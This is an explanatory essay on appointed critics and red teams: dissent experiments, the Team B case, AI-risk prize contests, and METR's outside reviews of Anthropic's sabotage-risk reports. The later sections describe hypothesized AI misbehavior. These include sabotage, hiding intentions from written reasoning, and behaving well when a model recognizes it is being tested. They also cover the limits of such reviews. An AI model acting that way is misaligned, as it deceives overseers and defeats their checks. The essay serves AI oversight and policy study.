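Independent evaluators can stop a company from controlling the evidence, but someone also has to look for faults in the conclusions that people draw from it. That is the job of a red team, a group of people appointed to attack a conclusion or a plan. (In AI the phrase more often means testing a model for harmful behavior, which is a different activity.)

People who want a conclusion to be true rarely search hard for arguments against it, and colleagues who see a flaw may keep quiet to stay popular. Appointing a critic gives someone a duty to look for flaws and an excuse to point them out. But if the critic objects to every plan, good or bad, listeners learn nothing from her objection until they examine her reasons.

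### Forms of appointed criticism

The simplest form is a devil's advocate, someone in a meeting who argues against the plan the others favor. The name comes from a Catholic official who argued against proposed saints, a role that Pope John Paul II reduced in 1983. A devil's advocate only has to find faults, but in dialectical inquiry a second team builds its own plan from opposite assumptions and then debates the first team. If an AI company had planned a release on the assumption that its safeguards would hold, the second team would assume they would fail and plan accordingly.

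Some organizations keep a permanent unit of critics outside the normal chain of command. Israeli military intelligence set one up after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack in 1973. Its officers write papers attacking the agency's assessments and send them directly to the agency's head and other senior decision makers, so the criticized analysts can't block the papers. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. Direct access to leaders doesn't guarantee that critics will see a danger or that anyone will act on their warnings.

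An organization can also offer prizes for outside criticism. This can attract people it would never have thought to appoint, including some who would refuse to work for it.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. On average, people who heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than the comparison group, which usually heard an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less consistent. Valacich and Schwenk later described the research more favorably in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, writing that both techniques had improved group performance. Some experiments scored predictions against known outcomes, but others relied on judges' opinions of a business plan, so "better" did not always mean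 more accurate.

Criticism can also make group work less pleasant. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. But the consensus groups' members were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more likely to accept the decision. A manager who judged the techniques by how people felt afterwards would therefore drop them.

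The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a critic's sincerity matters, in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case, and each learned that two others shared her preference for a low amount. In some groups, a further member argued for a high amount. Participants believed either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted all the arguments, which were identical in both cases.

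Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, while those who had heard sincere dissent considered both sides. In a second experiment, groups with a sincere dissenter also produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even when group members knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the position she was arguing. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Because they can't change a role-player's mind, they may feel less need to work out why she disagrees.

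These results concern how people think, and original thoughts can be wrong. An experiment with 135 groups of three provides better evidence on accuracy. Each group chose among four job candidates and could identify the best one only by combining information divided among its members. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favorite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began with a disagreement did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

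Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, and Nemeth compared it with sincere criticism, so a devil's advocate may well be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. An AI company whose staff all think a model is safe would do better to invite someone who doubts that than to assign a colleague to argue against it.

### Critics who persuade themselves

A critic who starts out pretending may come to believe her own arguments. Laboratory studies had found this in people assigned to argue for a position, and *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested for it at international debating competitions. Shortly before each debate, the organizers randomly assigned experienced debaters to argue for or against a motion. The researchers then asked the debaters about relevant facts and how confident they were in their side's position, with rewards for answering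 truthfully.

In *Self-Persuasion*, debaters' factual beliefs shifted toward the side they had to argue, and they became more confident that it was right. Prior opinions can't explain the difference because sides were assigned at random. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove it. An earlier version of the paper also reported changes in attitudes, but the published version's summary mentions only factual beliefs and confidence.

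Suppose two analysts both put the chance that an AI system will cause a serious accident at 10 percent. One is then assigned to argue that the system is dangerous, and the other that it is safe. After a month, the critic puts the chance at 13 percent and the defender puts it at 7 percent. Their average is still 10 percent, but a manager who had appointed only the critic would hear 13 percent. The critic's arguments may be valuable even though her estimate is less reliable than before she took the job.

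The same applies to employees whose job is to write the argument that a model is safe. They could become sincerely convinced that it is, even if they own no shares. A company could limit the damage by recording everyone's estimates before assigning roles, and by asking people who have argued neither side to make the final judgment. If it assigned roles at random, it could also measure how much the roles shift people's estimates, since any average difference between the two groups would come from the roles or from chance.

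Rotating critics may help less than it seems, because even a short appointment could bias a critic. In the debating study, debaters had begun to persuade themselves before the debate started. A long appointment might be worse, because the critic would also acquire a reputation for being right about the danger, but the study did not follow anyone for years, so it did not test this. Nemeth's results suggest that a critic who has convinced herself will stimulate more thought in others, but her own judgment may have become less accurate.

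### Team B and the Soviet threat

In 1976 the CIA let outside experts compete with its own analysts in assessing the Soviet Union's strategic forces. A presidential advisory board had pressed for the exercise because some members thought the agency's estimates were too complacent. Two groups of outsiders studied narrow technical questions about air defense and missile accuracy. The third group, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and is the one people usually mean by "Team B." Its organizers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the CIA did, as the team's report acknowledged.

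Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. The team also looked for evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without relying on sound. It found no such system, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. This reasoning breaks a rule of probability. If finding a system would have made the team more worried, failing to find one should have made it at least slightly less worried.

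A later CIA review concluded that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how quickly Soviet forces would modernize. The CIA therefore needed critics who thought it was too alarmed, but Team B pushed it to be more alarmed. Some of Team B's criticisms of the CIA's methods were reasonable, even though its conclusions were worse. It complained that analysts counted weapons but neglected Soviet doctrine, and that they assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

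A second team with the opposite suspicion would have given the CIA a chance to notice both kinds of error. Anyone who appoints critics of an AI risk estimate also chooses whether to look for errors in one direction or both. A foundation that recruits only people who think its estimate is too low will learn how it could be too low, and a company that recruits only people who consider its safety rules excessive will learn where it could relax them.

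### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for changing its views on AI. The fund estimated that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15 percent chance that humans would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. An entry that moved this estimate down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent could win $500,000, and a larger change could win $1.5 million.

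Publishing these numbers made it harder for the fund to praise a critic and carry on as before. Moving a probability from 15 to 7 percent divides the odds by about 2.3, while moving it to 35 percent multiplies them by about 3.1. A critic therefore needed slightly weaker evidence to win by lowering the fund's estimate than by raising it, though neither shift required anything close to proof.

The fund itself would have judged whether it had changed its mind. The prize money mattered little to an organization that had planned to give away at least $100 million that year, but a large change of view could have meant admitting that past grants were based on a mistake. As a partial check, the fund planned to have superforecasters award some separate prizes. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned. The contest ended before its deadline without a winner, so it provides no evidence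 about whether published thresholds work.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays:

| Prize | Authors | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| First | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Interest rates suggest that markets do not expect transformative AI soon |
| First | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is not evidence that AI will suddenly escape its training |
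| Second | David Wheaton | AI is very unlikely to become deceptive by default |
| Second | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events provide a starting estimate of the risk |
| Third | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| Third | Alex Bates | Taking uncertainty seriously makes low-risk futures more likely |

Most of the winners challenged reasons for expecting AGI soon or fearing it, which shows that the foundation was willing to reward people who disagreed with its concerns. The judges said they did not endorse every argument and had sometimes liked an essay for clearly defending a conclusion they rejected. The foundation did not say in its announcement that it had changed any of its estimates. Without published thresholds, outsiders couldn't tell whether the essays had persuaded it.

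### Outside reviews of a company's safety argument

AI companies have begun to let outsiders challenge their written arguments about risk. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 model posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for more capable models, for which company policy would require such an argument. An internal team that tests Anthropic's safety arguments also reviewed the draft.

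According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the full text, including passages Anthropic would remove from the public version. They also saw the internal team's draft review and some data from earlier tests. They asked the company to say in writing whether it could confirm a list of assumptions, then asked to interview employees who had not seen its answers. This is a good check, because a misleading answer would be hard to maintain if several employees independently contradicted it. But METR had interviewed only one employee when it published, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the new model.

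One of METR's questions seems to have made Anthropic's view of its own training more accurate. The company had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

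METR also disputed some of the reasoning, arguing that a model could have bad intentions without writing them down and might behave well in tests because it recognized them as tests. These objections slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still agreed that the risk was very low. Bowman and colleagues report that the two reviews led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might happen and supported changes to how the company trains its models. They did not accept every criticism and thought more time for discussion could have settled some disagreements.

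METR later reviewed two more Anthropic reports, both covering Claude Opus 4.6:

| Subject of the company's report | Changes in METR's list of objections | Anthropic's power over publication | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 (2025) | Significant ones fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 | Reviewed the text for confidential information and changed nothing | Agreed |
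| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Revisions removed 2 significant and 6 minor ones | Could veto the review, but only had one passage reworded | Agreed |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 (spring 2026) | Expected revisions removed 1 significant and 1 minor one | Could veto the review, but changed nothing | Agreed, but found the company's evidence inadequate |

The falling numbers are encouraging but don't measure accuracy, because a company can remove an objection by explaining itself better or claiming less, as well as by correcting an error. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. METR learned from one private answer that an experiment had problems that probably made the model look more capable of hidden misbehavior than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that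 result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

The report on automated research relied mainly on the staff survey in which, according to Anthropic, none of the 16 respondents thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. At first, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that one of them never directly answered the question afterwards, so the claim about all 16 was wrong. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

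The survey's answer options were also too coarse, which affected all 16 answers. The most reassuring option was "unlikely," which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an answer from an employee who thought there was a 45 percent chance would have counted as evidence that the model was safe. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting people give any percentage.

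METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. A company that reaches the right conclusion with a weak method may trust that method again for the next model, when the same conclusion could be wrong.

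Anthropic could have vetoed METR's two 2026 reviews, so readers could suspect that this was why METR agreed. But METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR's criticisms also make simple deference unlikely. A more serious limitation is that METR took many of the company's statements on trust, and the reviewers warned that their methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process.

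Anthropic arranged these reviews itself. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

### Access, protection and written answers

Critics need access to evidence that the people who reached a conclusion might prefer to leave out. METR could correct the survey result only because Anthropic told it how the five employees had responded. CNA reports that Anthropic is now developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and that those at the lowest level need approval to publish. Comparing what evaluators find at each level would be informative only if someone other than the company assigned evaluators to the levels, since the company may give the most access to the groups it trusts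 most.

Critics also need enough time to read the material they are given. If they can't read it, a company could hand over everything and still learn little from them. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had AI agents analyze much of the evidence on the Hugging Face attack, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

Protection matters for both the critics and the employees who talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni blames his firing by OpenAI on his contact with outside evaluators, a claim OpenAI disputes. He said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones.

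Critics have more influence if the organization must answer them in writing, accepting or rejecting each objection and giving its reasons. Otherwise it can forget an objection raised in a meeting, or answer only the weakest one. METR suggested in 2025 that Anthropic go further and state which pieces of evidence would change its conclusion if they turned out to be wrong. The accountability experiments Kunda reviewed are a reason to announce the duty to respond before the company writes its report, because a company that learns of it afterward may only look for better excuses.

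No published experiment appears to have tested whether judgments of AI risk improve when critics have access, protection or a right to a written answer. The experiments on dissent tested whether a critic's sincerity matters, and the debating study tested how a role affects the person playing it. Cases like METR's reviews suggest that access helps, but no one knows what Anthropic would have found without those reviews.

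A company could test whether outside critics improve its accuracy by following METR's recommendation that it make more predictions about how its models will perform. Before testing a new model, it could write down 40 predictions with probabilities and send a randomly chosen half to outside critics with full access. It would have to answer their objections in writing before setting its final probabilities, and it would review the other half in its usual way. If the criticized predictions had better Brier scores over several models, the critics would have made the company more accurate, not just more cautious.
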